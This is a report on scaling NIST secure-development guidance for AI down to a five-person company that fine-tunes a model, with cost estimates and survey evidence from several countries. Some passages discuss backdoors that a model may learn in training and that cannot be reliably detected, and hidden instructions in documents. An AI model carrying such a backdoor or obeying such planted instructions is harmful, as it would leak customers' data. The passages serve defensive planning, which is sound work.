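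For the human part of the review, the engineer who runs the cloud machines reviews the design of the model and the service, and one of the other two reviews the cloud set-up. NIST lets each organisation define "qualified", so this swap is formally acceptable. But the three have worked together from the start and will probably overlook the same problems.

Once a year, the company therefore exchanges reviews with another small software company that isn't a competitor. Each sends an engineer for half a day, under a confidentiality agreement and with no access to customers' data. If the company can't find a partner, it could hire a consultant for a day, which might cost $1,500. An outside review is the minimum because its value comes from a reviewer who is new to the work, and a template can't replace that person.

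### Logging and reading every exchange

Booth and colleagues recommend that developers log, analyse and validate all of a model's inputs and outputs. Storing them is cheap. Suppose brokers have 10,000 exchanges a day with the model, and each takes up 4 kilobytes, or roughly 650 words:

10,000 × 4 kilobytes = 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year.

At the same 2.5 cents per gigabyte, keeping a full year of logs costs less than 40 cents a month if the log contains only a reference to each document. Copying 100 kilobytes of policy text into every entry would add about 365 gigabytes a year and create a second copy of the company's most sensitive data.

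Reading the exchanges takes the most staff time. If each one takes a minute, reading 1% of them takes 100 minutes a day, about a fifth of one employee's time. Reading all of them would take 167 hours a day, or 21 people working full time.

A random 1% sample is also a poor way to find attacks. If ten of the day's 10,000 exchanges are attacks, the sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them. The company does better with a program that checks every exchange for a few warning signs: the name of another broker's client in an answer, hidden text in a document, an unusually long reply, or a customer who suddenly asks hundreds of questions. An employee then reads the 20 most suspicious exchanges, which takes 20 minutes a day.

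This is a limited form of analysis, and it will miss any attack that doesn't match a warning sign. The company records that limit instead of claiming to analyse everything. It also treats the logs as customer data, restricts access to them and deletes them after 90 days unless an incident is under investigation. The British code fits a company of this size better because it requires a company only to keep logs.

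### Scanning for backdoors

PW.7.2 includes scanning all models for backdoors. The company can scan its files for hidden programs, though with safetensors there is hardly anything to find. But it cannot reliably detect a backdoor that the model learned in training, for the reasons shown in the work of Souly and colleagues. More staff would not solve this, since larger companies have the same problem.

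The company can make a backdoor less likely and less harmful. It chooses a widely used model from a developer with a reputation to lose, because more people will have noticed any odd behaviour. It fine-tunes only on documents whose origin it knows. The limits that reduce the damage from hidden instructions also reduce the damage from a backdoor, because the model can't send messages or open other brokers' files.

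The company can truthfully promise in a contract to check every model file for malware and tampering, and to limit what the model can access.

### What has to come from suppliers

NIST recommends that a company and its suppliers agree on who is responsible for each task. A five-person company will rarely get an individual agreement, but it can use the suppliers' published documents to list who is responsible for what. This takes a few hours and shows which tasks nobody has taken responsibility for.

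| What the company needs | Who can supply it | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the original training data | Model developer | Record it as unknown, and prefer a developer who says more |
| Safety and security test results | Model developer | Run public tests on the original model before fine-tuning |
| Hashes of the model files | Model developer | Compare copies from two sources, then keep its own hash to detect later changes |
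| Warnings about newly found flaws | Model developer | Check the model's page and public databases once a week |
| Locked buildings, and separation from other tenants | Cloud provider | Choose another provider |
| Secure erasure of old disks | Cloud provider | Encrypt all data and destroy the key |
| Records of who opened which file | Cloud provider, once the company turns them on | Move the documents to a service that keeps them |

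The company's three engineers can test a model, so they can work round most of the gaps left by the model developer. They can't inspect a data centre to make up for gaps left by the cloud provider, so the company should be stricter about its choice of provider and accept only one that publishes the results of independent audits.

The company cannot close one gap in the model's history. If a company can't confirm where ready-made software came from, NIST suggests building it from source code that the company has verified. The equivalent for a model would be retraining it. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, that would cost about $1 million at the computing prices used for the EU calculation. It would also require the original training data, which the developer may never have released. The company can therefore only record the gap, as Booth and colleagues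 advise for parts of a model that secure practices do not cover.

Suppliers also change. The draft of SSDF 1.2 adds a suggestion that companies regularly check whether their software libraries have new owners. The company does this in its yearly review, when it also checks that each library still receives security fixes. It keeps its own copy of the original model in case the developer withdraws it.

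After the first week, the remaining work might take 100 hours over three months and then three hours a week, including time spent on logs. That adds up to about 260 hours in the first year, or 3% of five people's working time. At $75 an hour, it costs about $20,000. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that the reduced programme is a noticeable but not impossible expense for a company of this size.

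### If the company trains a capable model itself

Suppose an investor funds the company to train its own 30-billion-parameter model, which the company expects to be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model would probably meet the old US definition of a dual-use foundation model. The company would have no original developer to rely on, and several of the earlier shortcuts would no longer be reasonable.

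| Task | With somebody else's model | With its own capable model |
|---|---|---|
| PS.1.3: protect weights | Protect the layers, which may repeat customers' text | Protect all the weights, because a thief could not download them elsewhere |
| PO.5.3: monitor | Send alerts to a phone | Have somebody on duty at all hours, possibly a contractor |
| PW.2.1: review the design | Exchange reviews with another small company | Pay specialists before training begins |
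| PW.3.1: check data | Check files from known customers | Check a web-sized collection that nobody can read |
| PW.3.3: train on attacks | Rely on the original developer | Create the examples and test their effect |
| PW.8.2: test | Run 200 prompts | Hire an independent red team with the right expertise |

AI 800-1 would now apply as well. The company would have to write threat profiles, measure what the model can do, test its safeguards and record why it considers a release acceptable. A single red-team exercise could cost more than the whole $20,000 programme for the fine-tuned model.

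The cloud provider could help protect the model's weights. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that providers work with developers to match protection to the risk of misuse, so the company should ask what protections are available before it rents the machines.

A model just under the size threshold would be as useful to a criminal as a larger one with the same abilities, so the company should base its precautions on what it expects the model to be able to do. It also needs to work out what those precautions will cost before it accepts the investor's money, because the threat profiles and the plan for protecting the weights have to be ready before training starts.

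## Guides written for small businesses and the evidence on use

The five-person company had to cut down guidance that NIST wrote for developers of every size. Several governments also publish short security guides for small businesses, but most are written for businesses that buy AI products or need to defend against attackers who use AI. A company that fine-tunes its own model will find sound advice in them on logins and backups, but almost nothing on model weights or training data.

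### NIST's guides for small businesses

NIST (2024) published a Small Business Quick-Start Guide to the Cybersecurity Framework for companies with modest security plans or none. It is about nine pages long, with one page for each of the framework's six functions. It lists 41 actions, compared with 106 outcomes in the full framework. Most of the function pages have something to fill in or tick off, such as a list of accounts with a column for whether each has multi-factor login. The five-person company could use most of the guide unchanged, including the advice on multi-factor login and restricted access, which protect well against the stolen password it was worried about.

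The guide doesn't mention AI. It also leaves out secure software development, although the full framework has an outcome on it (PR.PS-06), and it doesn't refer readers to the SSDF. A small software company that read only this guide would protect its laptops and bank accounts, but might never learn that NIST has advice on building its product securely.

NIST's newer guide, *Small Business Cybersecurity* (Eliot, Marron and Thorn, 2026), a draft from April, is for even smaller firms, those with no employees apart from the owners. About 28.5 million of America's 34.8 million small businesses (81.9%) fit that description. Earlier editions were for small businesses in general, but NIST narrowed the audience in response to public comments. The draft is more than 40 pages long and includes scenarios for a lawyer, an online seller and a business consultant. Eliot and colleagues say that later publications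 may cover other kinds of business. Small software companies would be a sensible choice.

Congress is considering two bills to help small businesses adopt AI. H.R. 3679 would direct NIST to develop resources that help small businesses understand and use AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act*. The advocacy site Modern Action reports that the bill was most recently referred to a Senate committee and that funding would depend on later appropriations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Training for Small Business Offered in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would have the Commerce Department produce AI toolkits.

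### Australia and New Zealand

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence for small business*, published in January 2026, is the closest thing to an official AI security guide for small businesses. The directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, wrote the 11-page guide with its New Zealand counterpart and an Australian small-business association. It covers three risks: leaks of private data, unreliable or manipulated output, and weaknesses in suppliers' systems. It ends with a nine-item checklist that an owner could go through in an hour or two.

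The advice is practical for a company that uses a chatbot from a large provider. For example, some providers train their models on what customers type, so the owner should check the settings and contract before staff upload anything sensitive. The examples are also easy to understand, although the one on suppliers has no obvious connection with AI. It describes a data breach at an education business that hadn't installed a security update.

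The New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Joint Guidance* does not cover fine-tuning, protecting model weights or checking training data. It describes its readers as small businesses "using AI tools", so the focus on users is deliberate. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Secure Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Small and Medium-sized Businesses* (2026), a non-government guide, is also for firms that use generative AI.

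One item on the Australian checklist affects small developers. Buyers should verify that an AI supplier is committed to security, for example by checking whether it uses the ISO 27001 standard or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A shopkeeper may therefore ask a three-person developer the same question a bank would. The developer can pay for ISO 27001 certification, but NIST's framework has no certificate, so the developer can only describe how it uses the framework.

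Other Australian guidance divides readers in a similar way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024) introduced a fuller guide for medium-sized and large organisations. The agency's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) is for small businesses, but as possible victims of hackers who use AI. San Jose's *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses* (2025) reports that supply-chain guidance from October 2025 covers businesses that develop AI as well as those that deploy it. A small developer should probably start with the supply-chain guidance, even though it isn't one of the agency's small-business guides.

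### Singapore's certificate and subsidies

Singapore offers small businesses a certificate and helps pay for it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cyber Essentials mark* (2025) sets out the requirements in more than 20 pages. A company chooses the scope of its certificate, which can include AI, and has to meet every requirement within that scope. The company assesses itself, then an independent body checks the result. The certificate lasts two years.

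The agency assumes that companies with few resources are "generally not involved in developing or training their own AI models", so most of the AI clauses are about using AI safely. A company has to list the AI tools its staff use, including free ones, and record which data goes into them and comes out. Before approving a new AI product, a company may also check its source or scan it for malicious code, which is useful for developers who download models. This check is optional, whereas checking an acquired model is a high-priority task in SP 800-218A.

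A second certificate, the Cyber Trust mark, is for organisations with higher risks or more resources, including those that train models. A five-person developer may have the higher risks but not the resources. It can still apply for the simpler mark, and the agency suggests that suppliers of AI products include their whole development process in the assessment. The simpler mark would show that the developer manages its office network well and approves its software carefully, but it wouldn't show much about the model.

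Singapore offers small businesses more financial help than the American or British guidance does. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security* (2025) offers eligible small and medium-sized companies up to 70% of the cost of a security consultant. SGS's *Cyber Essentials Mark*, from a company that carries out the assessments, lists a further subsidy for firms with up to ten devices: $250 off the fee for ordinary security and $50 off for AI. The agency is also considering whether to require a mark from companies that handle sensitive data before they can bid for government contracts, which would give small suppliers a commercial reason to apply.

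### What British businesses do about AI security

The most detailed figures by company size are in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 British businesses between August and December 2025, including 1,154 with fewer than ten staff. It found that 21% had adopted some AI tools, rising to 39% of medium-sized businesses and 45% of large ones. IFF Research's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, an earlier study for DSIT, cites an estimate of 16% for April 2023, though that estimate may be based on a different question.

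Besides the 21% of businesses already using AI, another 10% were adopting or considering it. Ipsos asked this combined 31% whether they had security practices to manage the risks of AI. Of these firms, only 24% did, while 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no plans. Some weren't using AI yet, so they had less reason to have such practices. But even if every firm with practices was already using AI, they would make up only about 35% of users (24% of 31, divided by 21). The survey doesn't distinguish companies that build models from those that pay for a chatbot.

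A business's ordinary security depends heavily on its size. In the table, micro businesses have fewer than 10 staff, small ones 10 to 49, medium-sized ones 50 to 249, and large ones 250 or more. Cyber Essentials here is a British certificate for basic security, separate from Singapore's mark of the same name.

| Businesses that | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the government's code for software vendors | 21% | 23% | 29% | 51% |
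| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Had trained staff in security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Had a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Reviewed the risks from their direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Had an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |

The awareness figures are probably too high. More businesses said they recognised the code for software vendors, which was new to the survey, than Cyber Essentials, which the survey has covered for years. Some respondents may have said yes because the name sounded plausible. Without prompting, only 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre as a source of advice.

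Only 13% of micro and small businesses had heard of the British government's Small Business Guide, which contains basic steps for firms of their size. Even a short, simple guide can therefore go unread.

Businesses don't always act on the guidance they see. When prompted, 58% of businesses recalled some government guidance or campaign on cyber security. Of these, 46% had done nothing as a result and 38% had changed something, which is about 22% of all businesses. Micro businesses were less likely than medium-sized ones to have made a change (36% against 49%).

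### Who uses the AI guidance

Some companies that sell AI security services use the British AI code. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 such companies between November 2025 and January 2026 for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). When asked which guidelines they used to create or sell their services, 50% mentioned the AI code and 48% mentioned the European standard based on it, both without prompting. When asked directly about the code, 92% said they had heard of it, but only 16% said they referred to it when dealing with clients.

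These figures are encouraging for a code less than a year old. But the sample was small, so 50% means 25 companies, and those interested in government codes may have been more willing to answer a government survey. The companies surveyed sell security to developers, so the survey doesn't measure how many developers follow the code themselves. Thirty of the 50 companies had fewer than 50 staff, but the sample was too small to compare results by size.

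The sellers' answers give some idea of what their customers want. On a scale of one to ten, they rated customers' interest in secure development at 7.2 on average, and interest in deployment, maintenance and disposal at 6.2. Where interest was low, the sellers usually said that customers had other priorities, underestimated the risk or thought their existing security was enough.

The awareness questions in both British surveys covered only British documents and the European standard, so they can't show how many companies use SP 800-218A or the Generative AI Profile. A survey of model developers about both documents, with answers broken down by company size, would provide that information.

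### Staff, cost and overlapping documents

Very small firms rarely have anyone whose job is security. Ipsos found that in micro businesses, only 3% of the people most responsible for security had an IT job, while most were owners, chief executives or other managers. One owner had asked family for advice and found it "way beyond me". Smaller businesses also told interviewers that official guidance was for bigger companies with systems they didn't understand, and that they wanted simple step-by-step instructions. A company that fine-tunes models has more technical skill than most of these firms, but its engineers may know just as little about security policies or supplier reviews.

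The evidence on cost is harder to interpret. Pye Tait asked the AI security companies what an average customer paid per year for each of their most popular services. Of 236 services, 35% cost nothing and 37% cost £50,000 or more. DSIT concludes from the wide range of prices that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller developers.

That conclusion is too optimistic. The estimates come from sellers, whose average customer may be much larger than a start-up. Some services were still experimental, which could explain why some were free. A small developer that wants a day's review of its design needs something between the two extremes, and at most about a quarter of the services fall there. The choice may also be narrow, since smaller security companies typically offered only one or two AI services, most often penetration testing (attacking a system, with permission, to find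 its weaknesses).

General software security services are cheaper, and 39% of them cost less than £5,000 a year. It makes sense for a small team to buy these first, because a badly configured server can expose customers' documents regardless of how the model behaves.

Overlapping documents add to the work. Some security companies weren't sure whether the British codes contained anything new or only summarised existing advice. OpenSSF, an open-source security group within the Linux Foundation, has joined MOSAIC, a project that aims to map AI security initiatives to one another (OpenSSF, 2026). This would help a supplier whose customers all cite different documents, but a team that has not started on AI security would get more from a single short list.

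### Does following guidance reduce incidents?

The breaches survey doesn't show whether security measures reduce breaches or attacks. Large businesses have far more of these measures than micro businesses, but 69% of them reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of micro businesses. Large businesses are bigger targets, and DSIT suggests that small ones may miss attacks because they monitor less. A company that follows SP 800-218A and starts to log its model's inputs will probably also find more attacks in its first year than before.

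In the information and communication sector, the share of businesses that suffered a cyber crime fell from 43% to 22% in a year, while the share that reported any breach or attack stayed about the same. DSIT suggests that defences against the most serious attacks may be improving. However, the 22% figure comes from only 81 businesses, and nothing links the fall to a particular guidance document. Most of the crime in the survey was phishing, so it is weak evidence about data poisoning or the theft of model weights.

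The survey's cost figures make the financial case for security look weaker than official guidance suggests. Among micro and small businesses that had a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was zero, and 95% put that cost at £4,000 or less. The reduced programme in the worked example would cost about $20,000 a year, which a company is unlikely to recover through fewer everyday incidents. But the survey leaves out harm to customers and captures rare disasters poorly, and both matter more to a company that stores medical details than to a typical shop.

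Governments could learn more about whether help works by giving it to some small developers before others. If a subsidy scheme had more eligible applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery, test all the applicants' systems in the same way a year later, and compare those who got places with those who didn't. Testing would give a fairer comparison than counting reported attacks, because better-protected companies notice more attacks.

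### Better documents or safer defaults

Many people who want to help small companies think voluntary guidance won't reach those companies without templates, tools or money. The British figures support this view, since few small firms know the guide written for them, and nearly half of the businesses that recalled any guidance did nothing about it. The implementation guide that DSIT commissioned and Singapore's subsidies reflect the same view, although the announcements of the subsidies don't show whether the subsidies have improved security.

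Alternatively, small businesses can rely on suppliers and open-source projects to make the safe choice automatic. The breaches survey supports this too. Among British businesses, 24% had technical controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, but only 17% had heard of the scheme and 5% held the certificate. Many companies must have got those controls without the scheme, probably from their software or IT provider. Malware protection and firewalls, which come with most computers, were much more common (81% and 74%) than a policy of installing security updates within 14 days (34%).

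In AI, the Safetensors file format can protect developers who have never read SP 800-218A, since they will probably download models in it anyway. Open-source groups also help with work that small teams struggle to do by hand. OpenSSF offers courses for developers and a new guide to using AI to find and fix flaws. In a survey it supported, 58% of teams said they shipped code faster than security reviews could keep up. Those teams are unlikely to find time for another long document, but they could add an automatic check to the tools they already use.

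Suppliers' defaults can't cover every decision, however. A supplier can choose a safe file format for everyone, but it can't know that one broker's claims letters must never appear in another broker's answers. The developer has to make that decision, and a template that includes the right question would help. Defaults are also not always safe, as the Australian warning about training on customers' data shows, and customers don't always insist on better ones. A medium-sized company told Ipsos it had bought a customer database without multi-factor login, even though its own IT staff had raised the problem.

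Pressure from customers may do more than either approach. The share of large British businesses that require suppliers to hold a security certificate or meet a security standard rose from 21% to 41% in a year. Over the same period, the share of small businesses with Cyber Essentials rose from 5% to 12%, and one small technology firm said it was looking into the scheme "purely because clients are asking for it". The survey doesn't prove that one rise caused the other, and its sample of large businesses was small. Certificates also don't guarantee good habits. The share of small businesses that carried out a security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in the same year.

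Small developers should start with their platform's security defaults, because these take the least time and work even when nobody is paying attention. Public money would do the most good on what defaults cannot cover, such as a day with an outside reviewer or a completed sample threat list for a company that fine-tunes one model. Long guidance documents still matter to companies that never open them, because the engineers who choose a platform's defaults and the consultants who advise small firms need something to work from.
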